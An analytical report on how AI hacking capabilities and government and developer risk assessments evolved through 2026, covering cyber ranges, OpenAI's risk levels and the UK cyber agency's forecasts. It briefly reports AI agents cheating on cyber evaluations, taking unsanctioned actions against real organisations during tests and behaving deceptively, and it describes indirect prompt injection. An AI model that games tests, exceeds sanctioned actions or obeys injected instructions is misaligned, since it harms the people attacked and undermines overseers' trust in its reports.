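The Last Ones has no security staff monitoring the network and no defensive software, so a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The designers also ensured that a route to full control existed and started the model inside the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

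The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* (2026) quotes Oxford professor Ciaran Martin comparing Mythos Preview to a football striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper. But he also thought AISI's results showed that AI hacking was improving even faster than people had believed. Both points are fair, because every model faced the same undefended network. The comparison between models holds even if none of them could beat a competent defender.

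Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI used a simple agent and thought recent models would have got further on the ranges with more than 100 million tokens. It is hard to know whether these limits outweigh the lack of defenders, which makes models look stronger. A larger token budget would help a model try more routes, but on a real network each extra attempt would give defenders another chance to notice it.

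In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets a flag through a mistake in the test set-up may lack the skill the task was supposed to measure. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. That shows agents can act outside a simulation, but not how well they would perform against an alert defender.

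Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) cites another argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests yet caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. The lack of a catastrophe is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of harm, but a weaker reason to doubt the score itself, because OpenAI's safeguards, attackers' habits and the time it takes to plan an attack could all delay any effect.

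### What OpenAI's levels mean

OpenAI sets out its risk levels in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The cyber levels, paraphrased, were as follows.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives attackers little beyond what they already had, such as general help with programming | Removed |
| Medium | Makes attackers more productive at important tasks, for example by making them more than twice as fast | Removed |
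| High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes obstacles to attacking at scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations |
| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Much the same |

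"Hardened" means the owner has taken extra steps to secure the system. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development.

The rewrite made High somewhat easier to reach. A target now had to be only "reasonably" hardened, and a vulnerability had to be useful in practice rather than especially valuable. The later move to High may therefore partly reflect the new wording, but OpenAI did not publish ratings of the same model under both versions, so the size of this effect is unclear.

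The loss of the Medium risk level matters more for measuring uplift because it was the only level that OpenAI had tied to the time an attacker saves, which the company threat reports of 2024 left out. OpenAI could have tested for it by timing security specialists with and without a model, but it relied mainly on capture-the-flag tasks, which include no such comparison.

### From "low" to "critical"

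| Model | Date | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Low |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical |

The 2024 ratings had the clearest support from measurements. GPT-4o solved 19% of capture-the-flag tasks at school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level, according to its system card. A model that fails nearly all the harder tasks is very unlikely to break into a hardened system alone, so OpenAI could reasonably rule out the higher risk ratings.

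High scores are harder to interpret. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said that its models' score on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It still rated the newer model below its High capability level, but began planning as though each new model might reach that level. The exercises have no defenders, so a score of 76% doesn't establish that a model could attack a defended company, though it is too high to rule that out.

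In February 2026, OpenAI chose to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High and apply stronger safeguards under uncertainty. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. A real improvement in test scores prompted the rating, but the rating does not establish that the model could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

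On 7 August 2026, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level, just under seven months after the precautionary High rating.

Outside tests support a high rating but do not clearly establish Critical. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities in a range of targets. The company thought attackers could use it to do meaningful harm to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so the improvement did not extend to one of the skills that matter most against a defended network.

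OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. Irregular's "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard, so both conclusions could be right. OpenAI may also have used a differently worded definition, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to revise its rules that summer.

Exploit-writing tests from before Astra's release give partial support. UK AISI / CAISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and grades how far it gets towards a working attack. The most capable models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Chrome's engine is a difficult target, so the test is closer to OpenAI's definitions than most capture-the-flag tasks. But it supplies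 the vulnerabilities, which a model at the Critical level would have to find itself.

### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic had no equivalent scale of cyber risk levels. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds for some dangers, such as biological weapons, but the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) said the policy set no formal threshold for cyber. Anthropic instead judged in general terms that the models did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.

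In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic also reported signs of abilities that it had expected to see only later. This description was much less reassuring than the one from May 2025, but the company had no cyber risk rating to change.

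In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covered cyber in its own chapter, separate from the one on the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy. Anthropic had run out of useful exercises for judging the model's hacking ability, so it relied increasingly on real software, including the Firefox exploit test in which Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6. Anthropic then limited access to the model because of its capabilities, although no cyber threshold in the company's policy required this.

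The two companies' judgments are therefore hard to compare. OpenAI assigned a formal level in February because it could not rule that level out. Anthropic based its April decision on specific results, some of which outside maintainers could check, rather than on a formal level.

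## How did formal government and expert forecasts change?

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to compare over time than developers' risk ratings because its analysts use the probability yardstick. The agency has published three formal assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. The first appeared on 24 January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. The third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. The agency published it alongside its Annual Review of 3 November 2026, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK.

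### January 2024: phishing first

In the first assessment, the NCSC graded how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years.

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
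| Phishing, other social engineering, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Movement through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Theft of data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant. "Moderate uplift" is therefore less than "uplift", though a reader who doesn't check the key could easily assume the reverse. The NCSC did not attach numbers to any of the grades.

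The largest gain was in phishing by unskilled attackers. The NCSC thought this would matter for ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data for payment, because ransomware gangs often get their first access through phishing. It judged that AI would "likely" add to the global ransomware threat. It expected AI to help very little with moving through a network, where attackers have to respond to whatever they find.

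The NCSC's low grades for malware and exploits depended on its belief that AI could produce malware capable of evading security filters only if trained on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had large enough collections of malware to do this. Other actors would lack enough data, at least until they stole more. The states' access to data probably explains why their entry in the table is a probability instead of a size of uplift.

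The NCSC was less consistent about novices. In the text, it judged it "highly likely" that any limited uplift in malware, exploits, vulnerability research and movement through networks would go only to attackers who were already capable. Yet in the table it gave the least skilled group moderate uplift in malware and exploits, more than it gave organised criminals. These judgments are compatible if novices buy AI-enabled tools from more skilled attackers, a trade the NCSC considered almost certain to develop. But buying a tool is a different kind of uplift from being able to build one with a chatbot, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

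The forecast also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", which the NCSC defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It said analysts should keep the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malware and zero-day exploits. It did not explain how they would recognise a breakthrough. A series of moderately better models, like those that AISI tested from 2024 onwards, could make the forecast obsolete even if no single release counted as a breakthrough.

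The NCSC also proposed that an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would be a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test by itself, since attacks could increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

### May 2025: from phishing to vulnerabilities

Fifteen months later, the NCSC had changed its view of where AI would matter most, judging that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. In 2024 it had said only that AI was "likely to assist" with this work by making existing methods more efficient, and that the work would still rely on human expertise.

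Phishing, which had dominated the 2024 forecast, was still as much of a concern. The NCSC now thought attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI for it, as well as for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, basic malware and processing stolen data.

Part of the new concern was about known vulnerabilities. The NCSC was almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting systems whose owners had not installed the fix. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that this would contribute to a greater threat to critical national infrastructure, such as power and transport, and to its suppliers. It was especially worried about poorly secured operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery.

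The NCSC was a little less certain about zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, and named a smaller group of attackers. It judged that AI was "highly likely" to help skilled attackers find and exploit these flaws if they could adapt a model for the purpose or build their own.

By then, Google's Big Sleep agent had found its first flaw in SQLite, and Fang and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 could exploit published flaws. The NCSC made vulnerability research its main concern fairly early, most of a year before Anthropic's much larger searches. But it cited no evidence for particular judgments, so outsiders can't tell whether public research like this or secret intelligence changed its view. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the assessment, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

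The NCSC also changed its account of who could use AI. In 2024 it had stressed the data and expertise needed to train a model for attacks, though it noted that public models already removed much of that need for simple phishing. In 2025 it still thought only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential, but it judged that most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Their access to AI therefore depended less on what they could build and more on what AI developers released. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on such models and sell the results as a service, which would give novices some uplift "from a low base".

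### What was "unlikely to 2027"?

The 2025 judgment most relevant to AI agents was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance, which is still substantial.

The wording also required an attack to be both advanced and fully automated from beginning to end. GTG-1002 would not qualify because operators approved the important steps. An agent that broke into a badly protected website by itself would not qualify either, because the attack would not be advanced. The models that completed AISI's 32-step range in 2026 came closer, but they started inside the network and faced no defenders.

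In the meantime, the NCSC expected a lot of partial automation, which would keep people involved but let each of them do more. Skilled attackers would almost certainly experiment with automation to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and to rapidly change malware and the servers behind it to avoid detection. By 2027, they were "highly likely" to be using such automation to evade defenders and attack on a larger scale.

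It was unclear whether the forecast "to 2027" ran to the start of that year, about 20 months, or to the end, about 32. AISI estimates that AI capabilities double in months, so an extra year makes a big difference.

The NCSC had previously assumed no breakthrough, but this time it warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick would be a 55% to 75% chance. This was more realistic, but it makes the automation forecast harder to use because the NCSC did not say whether the 25% to 35% range already allowed for a surprise.

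The NCSC judged that if defences lagged or did not change, there was a "realistic possibility", or a 40% to just under 50% chance, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The overall probability would depend on how likely the lag was, which the NCSC did not quantify. It saw only a remote chance, at most 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore considered a "digital divide" almost certain, with some organisations keeping up with AI-enabled attacks and many others falling behind.

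The NCSC's press release was less careful with probabilities than its assessment. In the assessment, the NCSC wrote that "there is a risk" that developers would rush out products at the expense of security. In the press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, it wrote that they would "almost certainly" put speed before sufficient security. Someone who read only the press release would have thought the NCSC was at least 95% sure of this, but its analysts had given no probability.

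### November 2026: critical infrastructure

In the Annual Review published with its third assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine lists power stations, airports and hospitals among the possible targets. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also considered it "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations to achieve geopolitical goals. The NCSC judged it "almost certain" that AI would act as a "force multiplier", increasing what attackers could do with the resources they had.

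In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC judged more generally that AI was "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations, but "unlikely" to change attackers' goals fundamentally. According to The Straits Times, the NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and judged it "highly likely" that China intended to do so. In 2024 the NCSC had discussed highly capable states without naming any.

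The forecast of a ransomware attack on a hospital received wide coverage, and such an attack is much easier to picture than "an increase in frequency and intensity". The forecast is less dramatic than it sounds because a single attack would fulfil it.

The forecast could be right even if such attacks were rare. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report by the defence think tank RUSI on a lecture by Horne. That leaves about 50 other incidents a year, or 100 over two years. If, for illustration, each of those had an independent 2% chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. "Highly likely" would then be the correct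 term, although only two of the 100 incidents would be expected to be such attacks.

"AI-powered malware" is also a loose term. PROMPTSTEAL, which queried a language model for commands while it ran, would clearly fit. Ordinary ransomware written with a chatbot's help might fit too, but counting it would make the forecast much easier to fulfill, and investigators might never detect that a chatbot was used. A correct forecast would not show that AI had made the attack more damaging in either case.

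Horne's June lecture included a forecast with a lower probability but potentially wider consequences. According to RUSI, he said the NCSC assessed that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. Exploitation at scale is harder to carry out than one ransomware attack, so it makes sense that the NCSC called the first "likely" in June and the second "highly likely" in November. The change in wording does not mean that the NCSC became more worried over the summer.

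The main reports of the review do not give a new probability for fully automated attacks. The phrase "force multiplier" suggests the NCSC still expected people to direct most operations, but it doesn't show whether the NCSC had changed its 2025 judgment. The omission is awkward because models had by then completed AISI's range without human help, and because the period "to 2027", on its shorter reading, was about to end.

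Some people in the industry thought the agency was too relaxed. Anthony Young, chief executive of Bridewell, which provides security for critical infrastructure, told Infosecurity Magazine that the two-year warning "feels generous". He argued that AI was already helping attackers and that organisations could not test and install fixes as fast as others were finding flaws. His company would benefit from greater urgency, but the backlog from Anthropic's searches shows that fixes do lag behind discoveries.

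### The three forecasts compared

The next table follows five subjects through the series. The 2026 entries come from the Annual Review, Horne's speeches and reports of both. In the last three rows, the NCSC forecast a slightly different event each time, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean greater concern.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 | What happened to the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
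| More or worse attacks | Almost certain (95% or more): greater volume and impact | Highly likely (80–90%): greater volume and impact | Highly likely (80–90%): greater speed, scale and efficiency | Stayed, in slightly weaker words |
| New or existing techniques | Existing techniques improve; no probability | Highly likely (80–90%): growth comes from existing techniques | AI has not invented new ways to attack; no probability | Stayed |
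| Known vulnerabilities | Highly likely (80–90%): the race to install fixes gets harder | Almost certain (95% or more): attackers exploit them more effectively | Likely (55–75%): exploitation at scale in old technology across critical infrastructure | Changed: from a general trend to a specific danger |
| Advanced and automated attacks | Unlikely (25–35%): more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%): fully automated, advanced attacks to 2027 | No new probability reported | Changed in 2025 from advanced uses in general to full automation |
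| Ransomware and critical systems | Likely (55–75%): AI adds to ransomware worldwide | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%): critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Highly likely (80–90%): AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure | Changed: from a global trend to an attack on the UK |

The judgments in the table are less alarming than the headlines of 2026 might suggest. In January 2024, the NCSC was already "almost certain" that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. That is the strongest term on the yardstick, so later assessments could not rate the increase as more likely.

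The probability that the NCSC gave for an increase in the cyber threat may have fallen slightly in 2025, although the assessment is ambiguous. In its key judgments, the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, "leading to" more frequent and intense threats. In the body, it called an increase in volume and impact "highly likely". The difference probably comes from drafting, since nothing else in the assessment suggests that the NCSC had become less concerned. But a reader who compared only the probability words could conclude that official concern had eased between 2024 and 2025.

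The change is clearer in what the NCSC forecast. In 2024, it wrote mostly about AI improving phishing and helping novices. In 2025, it moved on to software flaws and the gap between well-defended organisations and the rest. By 2026, it was forecasting that named states would routinely use AI and that essential services would face a particular kind of attack.

The 2025 judgment was that attackers would almost certainly become better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. Horne's June forecast had a lower probability, 55% to 75%, but was more serious because it would mean attackers using AI against old equipment throughout the country's infrastructure.

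The NCSC kept its view that AI improves existing techniques. Horne said in November that the danger came from vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated "for far too long". In its review, as quoted by techUK, the agency wrote that "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them." Most of the intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2026 are consistent with this view.

In 2025, the NCSC warned that companies were giving attackers an additional way in by connecting AI systems to their data and machinery. An attacker could, for example, hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant would later read and obey, a method called indirect prompt injection. This is a partial exception to the judgment that attackers mainly use AI to improve old methods, but it does not contradict it, because the new opening comes from the victim's use of AI. The 2024 assessment had expressly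 excluded attacks on AI tools, so their appearance in 2025 partly reflects a wider remit. In 2026, the NCSC repeated the warning about AI inside critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*.

The NCSC did not update its table of uplift by attacker and stage in 2025, and this was the most useful thing it dropped. The table was crude, but nowhere else had the agency publicly graded the size of AI's effect. Without a new version, nobody outside the NCSC can tell whether it would have raised its "minimal uplift" rating for movement through a network after GTG-1002, or by how much. An annual update with the same rows and columns would have been more informative than a third set of probability words.

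Press reports made the series even harder to follow. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) used "will" in its headline and "likely" in its summary. On the yardstick, "likely" means 55% to 75%, while "will" implies certainty. The NCSC's term, "highly likely", lies between them. techUK also softened the ransomware judgment to "likely", and wrote that states "will be able to use" AI in cyber operations by 2028. The NCSC had already said in January 2024 that state attackers were using AI, and its new judgment was that they would do so routinely.

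### A second series, from scientists

The *International AI Safety Report* provides a partial check on the NCSC's judgments. Governments commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the independent experts who write it. It reviews published research on many AI risks, including cyberattacks. It does not use the British yardstick and mostly describes current evidence instead of forecasting events by a date, so only the direction of change is comparable between the two series.

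In the interim edition of May 2024, the experts thought AI could help individuals carry out attacks and could automate some tasks, such as social engineering. They had seen no substantial evidence that it could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers. Their view was close to the NCSC's four months earlier.

By January 2025, the experts were reporting significant progress in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said AI systems could handle cyber tasks of low and medium complexity, and that the risk was growing but still limited. Four months later, the NCSC made vulnerability research its main concern. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both groups had access to the same public research and their conclusions were therefore not independent.

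The February 2026 edition went further, reporting strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations. It noted at least one real incident in which people had intervened only at critical decision points, a description that fits GTG-1002. The experts knew of no attack that AI had carried out autonomously from beginning to end, which is consistent with what the NCSC had expected in 2025. This edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it could not include the steepest rise in test results.

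The experts were more cautious than the NCSC about AI's overall effect on attacks. In January 2024, the NCSC had been almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In February 2026, just after that period ended, the experts still considered it uncertain whether AI had increased the scale and severity of cyberattacks, because AI's effect is difficult to separate from other causes. The available evidence could neither confirm nor refute the NCSC's forecast.

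## What did governments warn of in 2026, and on what evidence?

The NCSC's formal assessments came out 15 to 18 months apart. During 2026, British officials also warned about AI in letters, speeches and blog posts, sometimes only a week apart. They addressed company boards and network managers, in looser language than the assessments used. Their tone became more urgent over the year, but their main claim changed little before December: AI was helping attackers find old weaknesses faster, so organisations should fix them.

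### Spring: from defence to alarm

In March the NCSC and AISI published their first joint message of the year, a post mainly about how defenders could use advanced AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. AISI considered the matter urgent because its own research showed agents making rapid progress on multi-step attacks. The two bodies asked organisations to prepare so that defenders could keep their advantage as models improved.

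Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Eight days later, ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders. The Record reported that they cited AISI's finding that the model was "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". But they asked for the same precautions as before. According to Wired-Gov, they asked boards to follow the government's code of practice on cyber governance, and businesses to use Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme aimed at the most common attacks. They also recommended the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to suspected break-ins.

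In their letter, the ministers claimed that AI capabilities were doubling every 4 months, which was less careful than AISI's research. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the ministers applied this estimate to AI capabilities in general. Their rounded figure may have been closer to the true pace than AISI's, because Mythos Preview then beat the trend AISI had estimated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI cautions against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure of capability.

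Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, was more restrained in a companion post. He expected AI to expose organisations that had not taken "appropriate steps" to protect themselves, but thought the ability to find flaws could ultimately improve security. A speaker quoted in ADS Group's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* similarly said frontier AI was enabling the discovery and exploitation of "existing vulnerabilities at scale", and blamed software makers who shipped flawed code and organisations that were slow to patch it or replace old systems.

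Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned of potential systemic risks, a claim about possible harm that goes well beyond anything AISI had tested. The Record reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, called on AI companies to go beyond selling products and work directly with the government on national-scale cyber defences.

On 23 April 2026, New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, advice for senior leaders and network defenders. The agency warned that attackers could exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale, and advised defenders to look for ways AI could help them too.

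Another page from New Zealand's NCSC, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, relied on evidence from Anthropic. It attributes to Anthropic the claim that Mythos Preview can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, but the next paragraph states as fact that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. That was also Anthropic's claim, an estimate based partly on a sample, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a government finding.

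### May to August: patches, agents and escaped tests

In May, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates. He said AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" made it more likely that people would find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. His claim about skilled users was narrower than Anthropic's claim that engineers with no security training could get a working exploit overnight.

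Whitehouse's warning is easier to check than most, because software makers publish their fixes. By November, open-source maintainers had patched few of Anthropic's findings, so that work had produced only a small wave of updates. Epoch AI found a spike in severe published vulnerabilities at large software organisations, which fits the forecast better. The slow progress in open source gives network managers fewer updates to install now, but leaves the flaws there for attackers to find.

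The government also had some experience of its own. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes the NCSC as saying that people in government were finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken "weeks or months to find". The NCSC presented this as a chance for defenders to get ahead of attackers. This is a direct claim about time saved, which the company reports of 2024 lacked, but it concerns defenders and has no figures.

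In early summer, governments mostly repeated familiar advice in a more urgent tone. The subtitle of NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk* was "why leaders must act now". *Frontier AI* (2026), published by New Zealand's NCSC on 18 June, told network defenders that effective security controls were still the best protection against newly discovered flaws.

By July the NCSC was less confident that defenders would keep their advantage. It warned in a blog post that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, according to the Scottish technology publication FutureScot. It proposed that defenders use AI agents too. "Red" agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would detect and contain break-ins as they happened. This was a plan for the future and offered little help against attacks that summer.

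In August the NCSC addressed a different danger, after AI models had attacked real organisations during tests. In a statement it published, Whitehouse said that models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet and had sometimes behaved deceptively. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for responding to incidents, because detecting them afterwards would not be enough. Most of the year's other warnings told potential victims to protect themselves, but this one was also aimed at the companies building and testing the models.

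### November: the NCSC's own cases

In *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*, given on 3 November, Horne (2026) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He explained that AI had made it possible to find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had put up with for years.

The Annual Review had some evidence for the second half of that explanation. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. All four methods are old. But the 88% figure doesn't show how many of these attackers used AI, or whether AI helped them get in faster.

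Three weeks later the NCSC published more direct evidence. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described attacks the agency had been seeing since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that coordinate AI agents through an attack. Security testers had developed these tools to look for weaknesses in systems they were allowed to attack. The best known was Artex, and the post named five others.

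According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It said the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Attackers could pair them with cheap open models or buy illegal access to commercial ones. This is a judgment about uplift because it compares attackers with and without the tools, but the NCSC gave no measurements.

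The post says that the tools the agents use give a typical attacker "no new capability", but also that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the first is about the individual tools and the second is about what an agent can do by combining them. Anthropic had made the same argument about GTG-1002.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists weaknesses that were all already known: poorly protected programming interfaces, default or leaked passwords, and configuration mistakes. The NCSC thought that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It asked organisations to find out what they had exposed to the internet, secure what they could and keep better logs. It also gave advice aimed more specifically at agents, such as limiting how many requests an account can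 make and planting fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch. An agent that tries them reveals itself and wastes some of its budget.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. It drew on a new result from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the range's security design.

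Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to full control. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research use. Defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that monitors individual computers for attacks.

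Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI gave the model no help beyond its goal, which was to recover the password hash of the research section's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and in Windows networks an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
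| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, a much clearer result than the 6 or 7 successes in 10 that the best American models had managed on The Last Ones in July. It might still fail sometimes, even on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same perfect score.

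Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

The result has several limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same help from them. No security team was watching the network. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, a step AISI had meant to test.

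AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results. Even this test gives no direct estimate of uplift, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can meet OpenAI's published definition by inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal, and Zero Energy comes fairly close to testing that. The alternative condition is exploiting zero-days in many hardened, critical systems, and a single simulated network can't show whether the models meet it.

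Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying the test did not prove AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The second caveat matters because attackers want stealth. The Record had earlier described leaked Chinese technical documents about building AI that could move through defended networks undetected, although those documents show an ambition rather than a working system.

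Haigh also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of real British enterprise networks on their own, especially those that did not meet the government's basic standards. His wording is hard to translate into the probability yardstick, which includes "likely" but not "possible". He didn't say how large the proportion was, so the claim would be true if the models could break into one badly protected network in a hundred.

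Haigh's timetable, "during 2027", was more cautious than his evidence required. He cited AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by 4 to 6 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put comparable open models between January and March 2027. Criminals can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, so a difference of a few months matters for how long organisations have to prepare.

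The NCSC asked organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, take unneeded systems off the internet, and assume that any exposed system they could not patch or monitor might already be compromised. It also said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Haigh acknowledged that the practical advice was more urgent but not new.

### Did the restraint hold?

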